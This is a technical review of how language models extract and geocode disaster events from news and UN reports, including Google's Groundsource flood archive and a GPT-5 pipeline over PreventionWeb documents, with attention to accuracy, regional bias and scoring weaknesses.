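| Name in the report | Correct entry | Agent | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| eastern South Sudan | South Sudan | Eastern Equatoria | South Sudan |
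| central Mediterranean | Mediterranean Sea | Mediterranean Sea | Davao, Philippines |
| Dar-fur | Darfur | North Darfur | Dar es Salaam, Tanzania |

Eastern Equatoria is a state in the south-east of South Sudan. If the report was about fighting or flooding in Jonglei, further north, the agent's pin would be in the wrong state. The "correct" entry is not much use either, because it covers the whole country. GeoNames has no entry for the eastern part of South Sudan, so every available answer is too broad or too narrow. Belliardo and colleagues had already named phrases such as "western Yemen" and "north of Baghdad" as an unsolved problem. A better system would draw an area instead of choosing an entry. *Coordinates from Context* (2026) proposes a way for language models to locate such combined descriptions, and a fairly small fine-tuned model did about as well as much larger ones.

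The rules placed the central Mediterranean, where many migrants cross from North Africa to Italy, more than 10,000 km from its true location, probably because GeoNames lists "central" as an alternative name for Davao. The agent rejected this match, as would anyone who read the sentence.

"Dar-fur" is an unusual spelling of Darfur, a region of western Sudan. The rules probably matched "Dar" and returned a city in Tanzania, about 2,700 km away. The agent identified the region but returned only one of its states, North Darfur. Exact matching counts both answers as equally wrong, but a reviewer would quickly notice a pin in Tanzania on a report about Sudan. A pin in North Darfur looks plausible and could draw supplies away from the other Darfur states.

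In both of its mistakes, the agent gave a more specific place than the text does. The prompt may contribute, because it tells the model to prefer towns over vague regions when the context points to them. Welscher, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Ask an LLM?*, found that open models also become less accurate as the areas get smaller. The best F1 scores in their test were 0.99 for the country, 0.92 for the state or province and 0.87 for the district. They warn that giving a geocoder a model's guess at the district may do more harm than giving it only the country.

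### Accuracy by region and income

Cafferata and colleagues report that their methods make the results more accurate and fairer, particularly for underrepresented regions. They measure fairness by the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among groups of countries, so a gap of 0 means that every group has the same error rate.

The evidence on finding place names is good. GPT-5 with marked copies missed 1% of the places in Africa, Asia and the Americas and 2% in Europe, and its miss rates for the four income groups were equally close to each other. A smaller ready-made spaCy model missed 28% in Asia and 25% in Africa, but 6% in Europe. The fine-tuned spaCy transformer was nearly as even as GPT-5 outside Europe, missing 4% in Africa and Asia and 3% in the Americas.

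The rate of false answers varied much more by region. Of the European places that GPT-5 marked, 73% were wrong, compared with 17% in Africa and 21% in Asia. Fewer than 2% of the literal toponyms in the documents are in Europe, so even a few mistakes there produce a high rate. European names in these reports probably also refer more often to donors and institutions than to places where something happened.

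For geocoding, the fairness claim is much weaker. The table shows the share of places for which each system failed to give a location within 161 km of the correct one:

| Group | Rules | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Asia | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Americas | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Europe | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| **Gap between continents** | **0.24** | **0.25** |
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Lower-middle income | 0.44 | 0.21 |
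| Upper-middle income | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| High income | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| **Gap between income groups** | **0.35** | **0.18** |

The agent made fewer errors than the rules in every group. The gap between income groups fell by about half, but this happened because the pattern reversed. The rules did worst on high-income countries and best on low-income ones, while the agent did the opposite. In low-income countries, the error rate fell only from 30% to 25%. Because the gap is the highest error rate minus the lowest, it does not show which group is at a disadvantage.

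The gap between continents did not shrink. The agent still failed on about a quarter of the places in Africa and Asia. The change helped most in Europe, where none of the relief operations took place, and least in Africa.

The European figures are based on very few places. If Europe's share of the geocoding sample was also below 2%, the agent's perfect score there comes from fewer than 20 names. A system with a true error rate of 15% would still get 19 out of 19 right about once in 20 tries. However, leaving Europe out makes the comparison worse for the agent, because the gap between the other three continents was 0.19 under the agent and 0.10 under the rules. The sample is small for these continents too. A difficult name that appears ten times in one of the 47 documents can count as ten errors, and Cafferata and colleagues give no margins of error.

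The tolerance of 161 km, or 100 miles, is also generous. Gritta and colleagues recommend it because gazetteers often give different coordinates for the same place, especially for large areas, but they note that it hides differences among the smaller errors. Goma, Bukavu and Kigali all lie within 161 km of one another, so a system could confuse any two of them and still be marked correct, even though Kigali is in Rwanda and the other two are in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The agent seems to have made few such near misses, because its recall rose only from 0.79 to 0.82 when the test allowed the extra distance. The rules' recall rose more, from 0.59 to 0.71.

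Other tests also suggest that language models handle some regions better than others. Welscher and colleagues asked nine models to name the country, province and district of each place without a gazetteer. On average, the models left the country blank for 58% of the places in Iran, 56% in Iraq and 33% in Sudan, and the province blank for 82% of those in Gaza. For Minnesota, they left the state blank only 14% of the time. Some of these blanks may be due to the answer format, since a model might not repeat the country when the place name is "Iran". About three-quarters of the test places were in North America, so the figures for other regions are based on only a few dozen names each. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), which tested models on reconstructing travel routes, also reports consistently worse results for the Global South, though GPT-4.1 did unusually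 well in South Asia.

Ronco, Delforge and colleagues (2025), in *Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models*, report no evident bias towards richer or better-documented regions. They used GPT-4o to tidy the place names in an international disaster database, then looked up each name in three geographic databases and scored how well the results agreed. They also compared the results with records that people had geocoded by hand, but reported the overlap only for the world as a whole, which could hide a regional difference as large as the one between Africa and the Americas in the agent's results.

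## Google's archive of floods extracted from news

Google built Groundsource, an archive of floods, by running Gemini on about five million news articles. Google released it in early 2026 with 2.6 million records of floods since 2000, and uses it to train a model that forecasts flash floods in cities.

### Floods that no gauge measures

Flash floods typically begin within six hours of heavy rain. They cause about 85% of flood deaths, according to World Meteorological Organization figures that Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) cite in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*. A forecasting model needs records of many past floods, each with a place and a date, to learn which weather leads to a flood. River gauges provide these records for rivers, but heavy rain can flood a street far from any gauge.

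Existing archives omit many floods, as Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen (2026) explain in *Introducing Groundsource*. Satellites miss floods that are hidden by clouds or that happen between passes, so their archives mostly contain large, long-lasting ones. The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), a joint project of the United Nations and the European Commission, has about 10,000 entries, mainly for high-impact disasters.

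*A new global dataset of geo-hydrological hazards and their impacts* (Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets, 2026) describes HazMiner, another system that extracts disasters from news. HazMiner found 784 floods, flash floods and landslides that each killed between one and nine people and together killed 3,578. None of them met the threshold of ten deaths that is one of the criteria for inclusion in EM-DAT, the most widely used international disaster database.

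### From one article to two records

An invented article, translated here from Portuguese, shows how Groundsource turns news into records:

> Friday, 13 June 2025. Families in Várzea and Iputinga spent yesterday shovelling mud out of their homes after last Tuesday's downpour put the streets under a metre of water. Shops on Avenida Caxangá have reopened. The council meets next week to discuss new drains, and forecasters warn that Olinda could flood at the weekend.

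Várzea and Iputinga are neighbourhoods of Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, and Olinda is the city next door.

Google first collects articles in 80 languages whose main subject is flooding, then extracts their text and translates it into English. Local languages matter a great deal. *A multilingual tool for the documentation of impactful geo-hydrological hazards* (Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets, 2025) reports that, in a test of an earlier tool, paragraphs in other languages outnumbered English ones by five to one in South and Central America.

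Translation can damage place names, though. "Várzea" is also the Portuguese word for a floodplain, so the neighbourhood's name could disappear from the English text. HazMiner reduced this risk by extracting locations with a multilingual model before translation, according to replies to the reviewers of *Unravelling information on impactful geo-hydrological hazard events with HazMiner* (Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets, 2026). Translating the text for other steps still took six months, even with a small model.

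Gemini then checks whether the article describes a real flood. Part of the prompt appears in *Google turns news reports into data with Gemini to predict flash floods*, from the newsletter alphasignalai. The prompt excludes articles that contain only warnings, forecasts, policies or preparations. The Recife article passes because it reports a flood as well as a warning and a council meeting. The prompt also excludes any article about separate floods in different places, such as one in Brazil and one in Italy. This prevents the model from attaching one flood's date to the other's location, but it leaves out small floods that appear only in round-ups.

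The next step is to find the date. Counting back from Friday 13 June, "last Tuesday" probably means 10 June, though some people would use it to mean 3 June. The families were still clearing mud on Thursday, which makes 10 June more likely. If the reporter had written only "the recent floods", the model could not have calculated a date. The errors that reviewers found included dates invented from vague reports, according to alphasignalai.

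News articles also cover old disasters. The prompt accepts past floods, so it can accept an article about a flood's anniversary, and the model must then avoid dating the flood to the week of the anniversary. Madureira, Niekler and de Brito (2026), in *The Course of News Events*, examined more than 150 bursts of German news coverage about landslides. Some were about court rulings on past disasters, memories of them, or studies of landslides in general. One of HazMiner's reviewers objected to relying on publication dates for the same reason.

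Google prompts the model to list specific places that flooded and to exclude broad regions and places merely at risk. Hameed and colleagues tested a similar distinction on tweets. The model should list Várzea and Iputinga but not Olinda. Avenida Caxangá is a harder case, because the reporter implies that the shops closed but never mentions water on the avenue. The system then matches each name to an entry in a reference database and takes the place's outline from Google Maps. For a small feature such as a street junction, it draws an area around a point.

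Finally, the system merges reports of the same place on the same or consecutive days. Suppose that another newspaper reported on Wednesday 11 June that Iputinga had flooded the day before and was still under water. The two articles would give two records:

- Iputinga, 10 to 11 June 2025
- Várzea, 10 June 2025

If Gemini had dated one article to 3 June, the archive would have gained a record of a flood that never happened. Merging would not have removed it, because the dates are a week apart.

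The quality filters delete records that cover more than 5,000 km², stretch more than 500 km across or last more than seven days. An article that named only the state of Pernambuco, which covers about 98,000 km², would therefore add nothing to the archive. The filters would not remove a flood recorded in the wrong neighbourhood or week, because its area and duration would still be plausible.

Each record gives the outline of the named place, which does not show how far the water spread. About 82% of the outlines cover less than 50 km², but the average is 142 km², so the rest must average more than 500 km², which is larger than most cities.

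### Records and floods

A single storm can produce several records in Groundsource. One in Recife produced two, and one that flooded 50 towns could produce 50 or more. Google describes the archive as 2.6 million flood events, so comparing that number with GDACS's 10,000 entries exaggerates how many more floods Groundsource contains.

HazMiner found a very different number of floods in a similar amount of news. It extracted 21,411 floods and 3,606 flash floods from 6.4 million articles published between 2017 and 2024. It groups paragraphs that are close in place and time, so the floods of July 2021 in central and western Europe form a single event with 31,992 paragraphs. EM-DAT has seven entries for the same floods, one per country. HazMiner's total also depends on settings such as the minimum number of paragraphs per event, and its developers agreed to test other values after reviewers asked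 them to.

Flood forecasting requires knowing which towns flooded and on which day, so separate records for each town are useful, but counting those records would give the wrong number of disasters. In *Dissecting Groundsource* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst rdjarbeng inspected all 2,646,302 records and found no duplicates. But the same flood could appear once for a street and again for the surrounding district, because the two outlines differ.

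### Checking a sample of the archive

Google's team checked 400 randomly selected records by hand. They judged a record close enough to be useful if, for example, it had the right administrative district or was within a day of the flood's reported peak.

| Result | Share of sample | Records in sample | Estimate for the whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both place and time | 60% | 240 | 1.59 million |
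| Not exact, but close enough to be useful | 22% | 88 | 580,000 |
| Unusable | 18% | 72 | 476,000 |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, assuming a random sample of 400, so the archive probably contains between 380,000 and 580,000 unusable records. According to alphasignalai, some of the errors place a city in the wrong country.

The sample is too small to show where the errors are. Only 4.2% of the records are in Africa, so a random sample of 400 would include about 17 of them. If half of all African records were wrong, the overall figure would barely change. The error rate there could be that high, given how often the agent that Cafferata and colleagues tested failed on African places. Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets (2024), in *A semi-automatic natural language tool to minimize systematic biases*, also list ambiguous place names among the main weaknesses of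 their tool for tropical Africa.

*Groundsource*, a conference abstract (Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), describes an earlier version of Google's archive with about 800,000 events and an estimated precision of 75%. The released archive is more than three times as large. It may also be more accurate, depending on how strictly the team judged the earlier version, since 75% lies between the later figures of 60% and 82%.

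To estimate recall, Google matched the archive against GDACS and found that it contained between 85% and 100% of the severe floods GDACS recorded from 2020 to 2026. GDACS grades its alerts green, orange or red, from lowest to highest. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) used 2,435 GDACS floods from 2016 to May 2026, of which only 88 were orange or red. If Google counted only orange and red floods as severe, its estimate probably depends on a small number of floods.

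Newspapers are least likely to miss severe floods, so a recall of 85% or more for these floods is a poor guide to recall for smaller ones. Google built the archive to capture those smaller floods, such as a flooded underpass or a few flooded streets.

Some of the matches may be coincidences. By rdjarbeng's count, 1,729,091 records date from 2020 or later, more than 750 a day. In a rainy season, the archive would often contain a record from the same region and week even if it had missed the flood in question. Moving the GDACS dates by a few weeks and repeating the match would show how often this happens.

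### Where and when newspapers report floods

The archive contains 40,581 records for 2000 to 2009 and 402,012 for 2024 alone. Most of this growth must come from the growth of online news, since it is implausible that floods became a hundred times more common. Zlydenko and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their abstract, but also suggest using the archive to study trends over time. Researchers who did so would first have to separate changes in flooding from changes in news coverage.

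| Region | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 590,000 | 22.3% |
| South-east Asia | 489,000 | 18.5% |
| South Asia | 484,000 | 18.3% |
| North America | 412,000 | 15.6% |
| South America | 249,000 | 9.4% |
| East Asia | 180,000 | 6.8% |
| Africa | 111,000 | 4.2% |
| Other regions | 131,000 | 4.9% |

rdjarbeng calculated these figures using the centre of each record's outline. By the same analysis, Africa has about 17% of the world's population, four times its share of the records. This is a rough measure of the gap, because floods do not occur in proportion to population. But Europe has fewer people than Africa and more than five times as many records, which differences in rainfall are unlikely to explain.

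The analysis suggests several causes but does not measure how much each contributes. Google indexes fewer African news outlets, many people in rural Africa get their news from local radio, and many African languages are probably not among the 80 that the system handles. As a test, rdjarbeng used a similar method on disease outbreak reports from the World Health Organization, and 50.7% of the resulting events were in Africa. This shows that the choice of texts strongly affects the result, but not that language models work as well on African news as on European news.

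Madureira and colleagues measured gaps in coverage more directly, by searching German news from 2000 to 2024 for 2,014 landslide disasters from EM-DAT. They found no coverage of 57.7% of them. The test was lenient, because any German article about landslides in the right country counted if the coverage began between one day before the disaster and five days after it. When they started from the news instead, 35.8% of the bursts of coverage were about Europe, but only 9.7% of the bursts that matched a known disaster were.

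German newspapers pay more attention to nearby countries, so the gap in Groundsource should be smaller than theirs wherever it includes local newspapers. The two gaps would be most similar in countries where foreign media provide most of the online coverage.

### What a forecasting model can tolerate

A forecasting model learns from many records together, so it can tolerate random errors. Suppose a city has 100 days of extreme rain in five years and floods on all of them. The archive has 100 records for the city, 82 with the right date and 18 with random dates. The link between rain and floods would still be obvious, because about 83 of the 100 days of extreme rain would have a flood record, compared with 17 (1%) of the other 1,726 days.

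Small errors in location matter even less, because Google's forecasts use squares of 20 by 20 km. Recife covers about 220 km², so it could fit with Olinda inside one 400 km² square. If the archive placed the flood in the wrong neighbourhood of Recife, the flood would usually still fall in the same square, and the model would learn the same thing.

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. If Gemini often used the publication date as the date of the flood, a model trained on the archive would learn that floods come a day or two after the rain. If Gemini recorded warnings as floods, the model would learn to predict warnings. The quoted part of the prompt doesn't distinguish flash floods from other kinds, so the archive probably also includes river floods caused by rain far upstream. The filter on records longer than seven days removes only some of these.

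Floods missing from the archive also cause a consistent error if the model treats a day without a record as a day without a flood. Suppose newspapers reported only a quarter of the floods in the same city. About 21 of the 100 wettest days would have a record, and the model would learn that extreme rain floods the city about one time in five, when it always does. An agency using the same alert threshold everywhere would then warn this city too rarely. Forecasts are therefore likely to be least reliable where there is the least news coverage.

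Checking dates against rainfall could remove some of the errors. Kawakami, Cayan and colleagues (2026) did this in *DELUGE* with American flood insurance claims, which they used to train a model that predicts damage from heavy rain. They accepted the date on a claim if more than 10 mm of rain fell in the wettest hour of that day. Otherwise they searched the three days before and after, and moved the claim to the day with the heaviest hour if that hour passed the same threshold. They kept the original date for 81.1% of claims, changed it for 12.9% and discarded the other 6.0%. People had entered these dates on forms, so a training set can contain many doubtful dates even when no language model extracted them.

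The same rule could correct many dates in Groundsource, but it would miss a wrong date if it also rained that day. June is in Recife's rainy season, so the rule might well accept 3 June. The rule would also delete real floods caused by burst dams or high tides, but this would do little harm here because Google's model does not try to predict them.

A responder or planner has to rely on individual records. If 18% of records are unusable and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three floods recorded in a district is unusable is about 45% (1 − 0.82³). Zlydenko and colleagues mention urban planning, insurance and emergency response among the uses of historical flood records, and in each a single false record can affect a decision about one place.

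The planner also cannot quickly check a record. Each one contains an identifier, an outline, an area and two dates, and rdjarbeng notes that it has no link to the source article and no confidence score. HazMiner's developers published the addresses of their source articles and plan to add a quality rating for each event. The system in *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* keeps supporting passages from the official documents it reads. With a link to the article about Recife, the planner could quickly settle whether the date was 3 or 10 June.

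### Forecasts trained on the archive

Google began publishing the forecasts in March 2026 on Flood Hub, its public flood warning site. For each square, the model estimates the probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. Its inputs are the past seven days of weather, the next day's forecast, and fixed features of the area such as terrain, soil and urban density, according to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*. It covers only squares with more than about 100 people per km², because newspapers report too few rural floods to train it elsewhere.

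Zlydenko and Cohen measured their model's precision against Groundsource and its recall against GDACS. They found that both were as high in much of South America and South-east Asia as in the richest countries. They give the results as maps with a colour scale that stops at 50%, but no overall figure. On the same measures, they estimated that flash flood warnings from the US National Weather Service have a precision of 44% and a recall of 22%, and they report similar results for their model in many of the countries that flood most often.

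This comparison probably understates how useful the American warnings are. To match Google's format, Zlydenko and Cohen converted them to 20 km squares and 24-hour periods. The Weather Service uses local radar to warn much smaller areas at shorter notice, and a driver deciding whether to use an underpass needs that detail. Google's forecasts are more valuable in countries without such radar, where people may otherwise get no warning.

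Both systems' true precision is higher than the reported figures, because an alert for a real flood that no newspaper reported counts as a false alarm. Zlydenko and Cohen checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, but they do not give the number. When tested against Groundsource, the model can also score higher by predicting which floods will reach the news. Urban density is one of its inputs, so it could learn that reports are more common in large cities.

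The recall of the forecasts is unknown for many African countries because Zlydenko and Cohen left out countries with fewer than ten GDACS floods. Thin news coverage in these countries also makes Groundsource a poor substitute for GDACS. In at least one case during the trial period, a disaster authority in southern Africa received an alert, confirmed the flood on the ground and sent a humanitarian worker to oversee the response.

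## Building event records from United Nations documents

PreventionWeb, the online library of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), holds more than 80,000 documents. Many are policy reports and risk assessments that mention disasters years after they happened, whereas news articles usually appear within days. These reports often mention several disasters on a page, and often to make a point about something else. In *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*, Andreozzi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to turn 10,000 of the library's documents into event records.

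Models can make mistakes with such documents that are rarer with news. A flood in a city's emergency plan may be made up for an exercise. A date may be that of a workshop, and a place may be the area a ministry governs. The 10,000 documents also included 2,086 pages about meetings and 431 job advertisements. GPT-5 produced 3,572 records from 1,913 documents, including seven of the job advertisements.

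### One form per disaster

For each disaster, GPT-5 fills in a form with ten fields. Four give the hazard, the dates, the affected places and a tag for each place, such as "city" or "country". Another lists up to five impacts, and another up to three short pieces of evidence from the text. The other four hold the model's rating of its own confidence, a note of any missing information, and yes-or-no answers on whether the event has enough support for someone to check it and whether the document or a section of it is mainly about that event.

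One of the documents is a 2014 study of how Hurricane Sandy disrupted New York's infrastructure. GPT-5 recorded the hazard as "Cyclone, Hurricane and Typhoon" and the date as 29 October 2012. It listed the locations as New York City, Manhattan, Brooklyn, and two places in New Jersey where refineries shut down, Port Reading and Linden.

The model must choose the hazard from PreventionWeb's list of 24 labels, so typhoons and storm surges share a label. The places it should extract are much the same as Hameed and colleagues' impacted locations. It must not give a whole country as the location of an earthquake or a landslide. After an industrial accident, it should leave out places downwind, so a record of the Chernobyl disaster would omit the parts of Belarus where fallout landed.

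Andreozzi and colleagues tried five prompts on 400 documents and chose the one that produced the most output. With that prompt, GPT-5 reported high-confidence events in 58 documents and produced 153 shapes on the map. No other prompt yielded more than 44 such documents or 70 shapes. These totals are a weak reason to prefer the prompt, because one that led GPT-5 to invent events would also have produced high totals.

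### What a schema guarantees

The form is a schema, a machine-readable description of which fields an answer has and what kind of value each accepts. The team used OpenAI's Structured Outputs, a feature that makes a model follow a schema through constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. As *ExtractBench* (2026) explains, the provider turns the schema into a grammar that restricts which tokens are valid at each step. If A is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token t gets the new probability

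p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over every s in A

and every other token gets 0.

Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no". Without this constraint, the model would write "unclear" with a probability of 0.5, "yes" with 0.3 and "no" with 0.2. The constraint raises the probability of "yes" to 0.6 and "no" to 0.4. The answer will have the right form, but readers can't tell from it that the model would most likely have written "unclear".

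The schema therefore guarantees a record's format but not its accuracy. According to OpenAI's guide, *Structured outputs*, the model will not omit a required field or use a value outside a fixed list, but its answers can still contain mistakes, and it may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. Andreozzi and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing GPT-5 to return an empty list.

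*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on whether their answers fit a required schema and whether the values in them were correct. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right. In one of the paper's examples, a model lists someone's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supports only "country music artist", and the answer passes every check of its form. Part of the gap is due to wording, because the scoring is strict and "United States" counts as wrong where the correct answer is "American".

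Constrained decoding can reduce accuracy when the schema is complicated, according to *ExtractBench*. Without the constraint, a model that has trouble with one part of a form can skip it and still get the rest right. The UNDRR form is fairly simple, so this problem is probably smaller there.

The schema defines the hazard field as ordinary text and does not restrict it to the 24 listed labels. The list is apparently a rule in the prompt that GPT-5 could have broken, but an automatic check of 3,760 hazard labels found none outside it. Four records broke the rule against naming a country alongside places inside it. One of them, for the 1988 earthquake in Armenia, lists both the town of Spitak and Armenia, so a map would shade the whole country.

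### Scores on 217 documents

To measure accuracy, the team labelled 217 documents by hand without looking at any model's output. They found at least one event in 171 documents and none in 42, and marked the other four as unclear. They then ran ten language models and an older type of system on the same texts. The F1 scores below cover the 171 documents with events.

| System | All fields | Hazards | Places, exact | Places, approximate | Years | Evidence found word for word |
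|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.866 | 0.919 | 0.643 | 0.829 | 0.896 | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.860 | 0.922 | 0.663 | 0.803 | 0.914 | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.812 | 0.898 | 0.591 | 0.765 | 0.840 | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.809 | 0.897 | 0.581 | 0.758 | 0.843 | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.797 | 0.868 | 0.616 | 0.737 | 0.851 | 94.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.682 | 0.793 | 0.432 | 0.570 | 0.815 | 92.3% |
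| spaCy and rules | 0.442 | 0.674 | 0.201 | 0.303 | 0.575 | 100% |

The older system makes a record whenever a hazard word appears with a place and a date in the same or a neighbouring sentence. It found 306 of the 708 places and added 1,008 wrong ones. In the test by Cafferata and colleagues, a newer spaCy model found place names about as well as GPT-5, so much of the gap here probably comes from differences in deciding which places a disaster hit.

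The overall scores overstate how accurately the records would appear on a map, because the scoring accepts approximate place names. Two names match fully if one contains all the words of the other. "Port Reading" therefore correctly matches "Port Reading, New Jersey", but "Guinea" would also match "Papua New Guinea". When the names had to match exactly, F1 fell to 0.663 for GPT-5 and 0.643 for GPT-5.4. Only the year of a date is scored, so a record that puts a November flood in June still counts as correct. Even with this lenient scoring, GPT-5 got every hazard, place and year right, with nothing added, in only 44.4% of the documents.

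GPT-5 also reported events in 11 of the 46 documents (24%) labelled "no" or "unclear". This probably exaggerates how often it does so in the whole collection, because the team drew 167 documents from those in which GPT-5's original run had found an event, and only 50 at random from all the others. Ten of the 46 came from the first group, so GPT-5 had already made a wrong, or at least doubtful, decision on them. Those ten make up 6% of the 167 documents, which is a better guide to the error rate. At that rate, about 115 of the 1,913 documents with records should have had none.

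The same choice makes GPT-5 look better at finding events than it is. In the test, it detected events in 165 of the 171 documents that had them, a recall of 96%. But the original run had already found events in 168 of those 171, so this figure mostly measures how consistent GPT-5 is between runs. Among the 50 documents drawn at random, people found events in 14, and the original run had found them in 11 of these, a recall of 79%. With so few documents, the true recall could be anywhere between about 50% and 95%.

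Andreozzi and colleagues point out that the comparison with the other models may also be slightly unfair, because they chose the prompt by looking at GPT-5's output. They advise against ranking models whose scores differ by less than 0.01. They did all the labelling themselves and do not report how well people agree on the task.

### Two floods in one report

Before scoring a document, the team pooled its hazards, places and years into three lists. This hides one of the most serious mistakes a system can make, which is to attach a place to the wrong event. Suppose that a report contains this invented passage:

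> The new drainage plan follows two floods. In 2016 the river flooded Hexham, and in 2021 a blocked culvert flooded Morpeth.

| Output | Records | Pooled lists | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flood, Hexham, 2016; flood, Morpeth, 2021 | Flood; Hexham, Morpeth; 2016, 2021 | 1.00 |
| Places swapped | Flood, Morpeth, 2016; flood, Hexham, 2021 | Flood; Hexham, Morpeth; 2016, 2021 | 1.00 |
| Events merged | Flood, Hexham and Morpeth, 2016 and 2021 | Flood; Hexham, Morpeth; 2016, 2021 | 1.00 |

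All three outputs get a perfect score, but only the first would map the 2021 flood to the right town. Anyone who compared the swapped records with rainfall data would look up the wrong year for both towns.

Andreozzi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not test this, and explain that labelling each event separately would have cost too much. GPT-5 found a single event in 1,187 of the documents, so the other 2,385 records (67%) come from documents with two or more. It is unknown how many of these records have the wrong place or date.

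Political scientists have worked for longer on the problem of matching events to their locations, because they map battles and protests from news reports. Halterman (2019), in *Geolocating Political Events in Text*, treats it as a separate task between extracting events and geocoding places. In one example sentence, a spokesperson for Ankara says that the Turkish army and its allies had established a foothold in the Syrian towns of Tadif and Al-Bab and then attacked nearby Bza'a. The foothold should be linked to the first two towns and the attack to Bza'a. "Ankara" refers to the Turkish government here, so neither event should be placed in the city.

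Choosing the place name nearest to the verb is a poor way to locate an event. In Halterman's study, this rule reached an F1 of 0.27 on hand-labelled sentences, while a neural network trained on such sentences reached 0.84. *Lost in Space* (2016) describes an event in Guangdong, China, that a dataset had assigned to the place the news was reported from, apparently because that name was closest to the verb. Halterman worked with single sentences, however, and a UN report may name the affected town a page after it mentions the flood.

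The remedy is to score whole records, matching each one to a labelled event and counting a place as right only if it belongs to that event. *Wikimpacts 1.0* (Li, Thiery and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It used GPT-4o to build a database of 2,726 storms, floods and other climate disasters from Wikipedia, and compared the results with 156 human-annotated events. On an error scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.05 for timing and 0.03 for deaths, but 0.29 for displaced people. The database also attaches each impact to a place, such as 23 deaths in the Belgian town of Pepinster during the floods of July 2021. However, the error scores are for each event as a whole, so they do not show how often a local figure is attached to the wrong town.

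### Quotations and paraphrases

The evidence field lets a reviewer check a record without reading the whole document. If the evidence is a quotation, the reviewer can search for it and read the sentences around it. In the test, a program found 72.0% of GPT-5's pieces of evidence word for word in the source, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4 and 90.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Some of the missing pieces may be paraphrases rather than inventions. The instructions allow paraphrases and limit each piece to 25 words, which makes a model more likely to shorten long sentences. For example, the study of Hurricane Sandy reports that three health care facilities in Manhattan and Brooklyn had to evacuate all their patients because of the power cut. If a model wrote "Three facilities evacuated patients after losing power", a search would not find that sentence, although it is true. A search would also fail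 to find an invented evacuation in Queens, so a reviewer would have to read the passage to distinguish the paraphrase from the invention.

A model can also quote the source accurately in support of a wrong record. In the swapped version of the two floods, it could quote "a blocked culvert flooded Morpeth" word for word as evidence for the 2016 flood. Llama 4 Maverick's evidence was in the source 92.3% of the time, but its F1 for exact place names was only 0.432. The older system scores 100% on evidence because it copies it from the source, but it produces the worst records of all the systems.

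Checking would be easier if the team required exact quotations and had a program send back any record whose quotation is not in the text. This would catch invented sentences with almost no effort, leaving reviewers to judge whether the quotation supports the hazard, date and place.

Such a check would miss some of the errors the team found. One record of a 1976 earthquake lists the Motagua Fault in Guatemala as its only location, but the text probably names the fault as the earthquake's source, not as a damaged place. Six records from one document have the date "past two years before 2010-10", which a program could misread as October 2010. Another record dates Cape Town's drought to 2018, the year the source document came out. The drought lasted from 2015 to 2018, so the model may have taken the year from the text or from the publication date.

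### From place names to shapes

The system uses the geocoder Nominatim to look up each place in OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers maintain. Nominatim returned only two of the 117 street-level locations in Bangalore, but it did much better with the towns and provinces in UN documents, finding a match for 4,435 of 5,463 place names (81%).

A match can still be wrong, so the team checked a random sample of 75:

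| Result | Places | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right place and right extent | 58 | 77.3% | 66.7% to 85.3% |
| Right place, wrong extent | 16 | 21.3% | 13.6% to 31.9% |
| Wrong place | 1 | 1.3% | 0.2% to 7.2% |

Nominatim therefore almost always chose the right place, but about one shape in five covered too much or too little ground. If a report names a town and the map shades the district of the same name, villages that stayed dry will appear to have flooded. If names without a match count as failures, only about 63% of all place names got the right shape. The audit also does not show whether the disaster hit the place. A correct outline of a river would pass even if a landslide had only blocked the river.

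### The first 12,000 characters

GPT-5 received only the first 12,000 characters of each document, to keep the cost down. The median institutional report is 30,040 characters long, so the model received about 40% of a typical one. The prompt includes an instruction to search case studies and annexes, but annexes come at the end, usually past the cutoff.

The test does not measure this loss because the people who labelled the documents also saw only the first 12,000 characters. GPT-5 found 88% of the labelled items in that text, but its recall for whole documents must be lower unless the later pages contain almost no events. Andreozzi and colleagues treat a document without records as unassessed rather than free of disasters.

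Giving the model whole reports would cost more and might make it less accurate. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the best model got 83.0% of values right on Wikipedia passages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. They attribute the drop to length, although spoken conversation is also harder to follow. Splitting each report into sections would keep the texts short but could separate a flood's date from its location.

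The collection also reflects which disasters policy writers choose to discuss. The most common years are 2011, 2010 and 2004, when the tsunami in Japan, the earthquake in Haiti and the Indian Ocean tsunami occurred. Many documents revisit such disasters, and the system does not merge records of the same disaster. Counting the 3,572 records would therefore measure how often PreventionWeb's documents discuss a disaster. The team intends the records for people who review and extend disaster databases, and rules out operational, insurance and legal uses.

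### Geocoding EM-DAT

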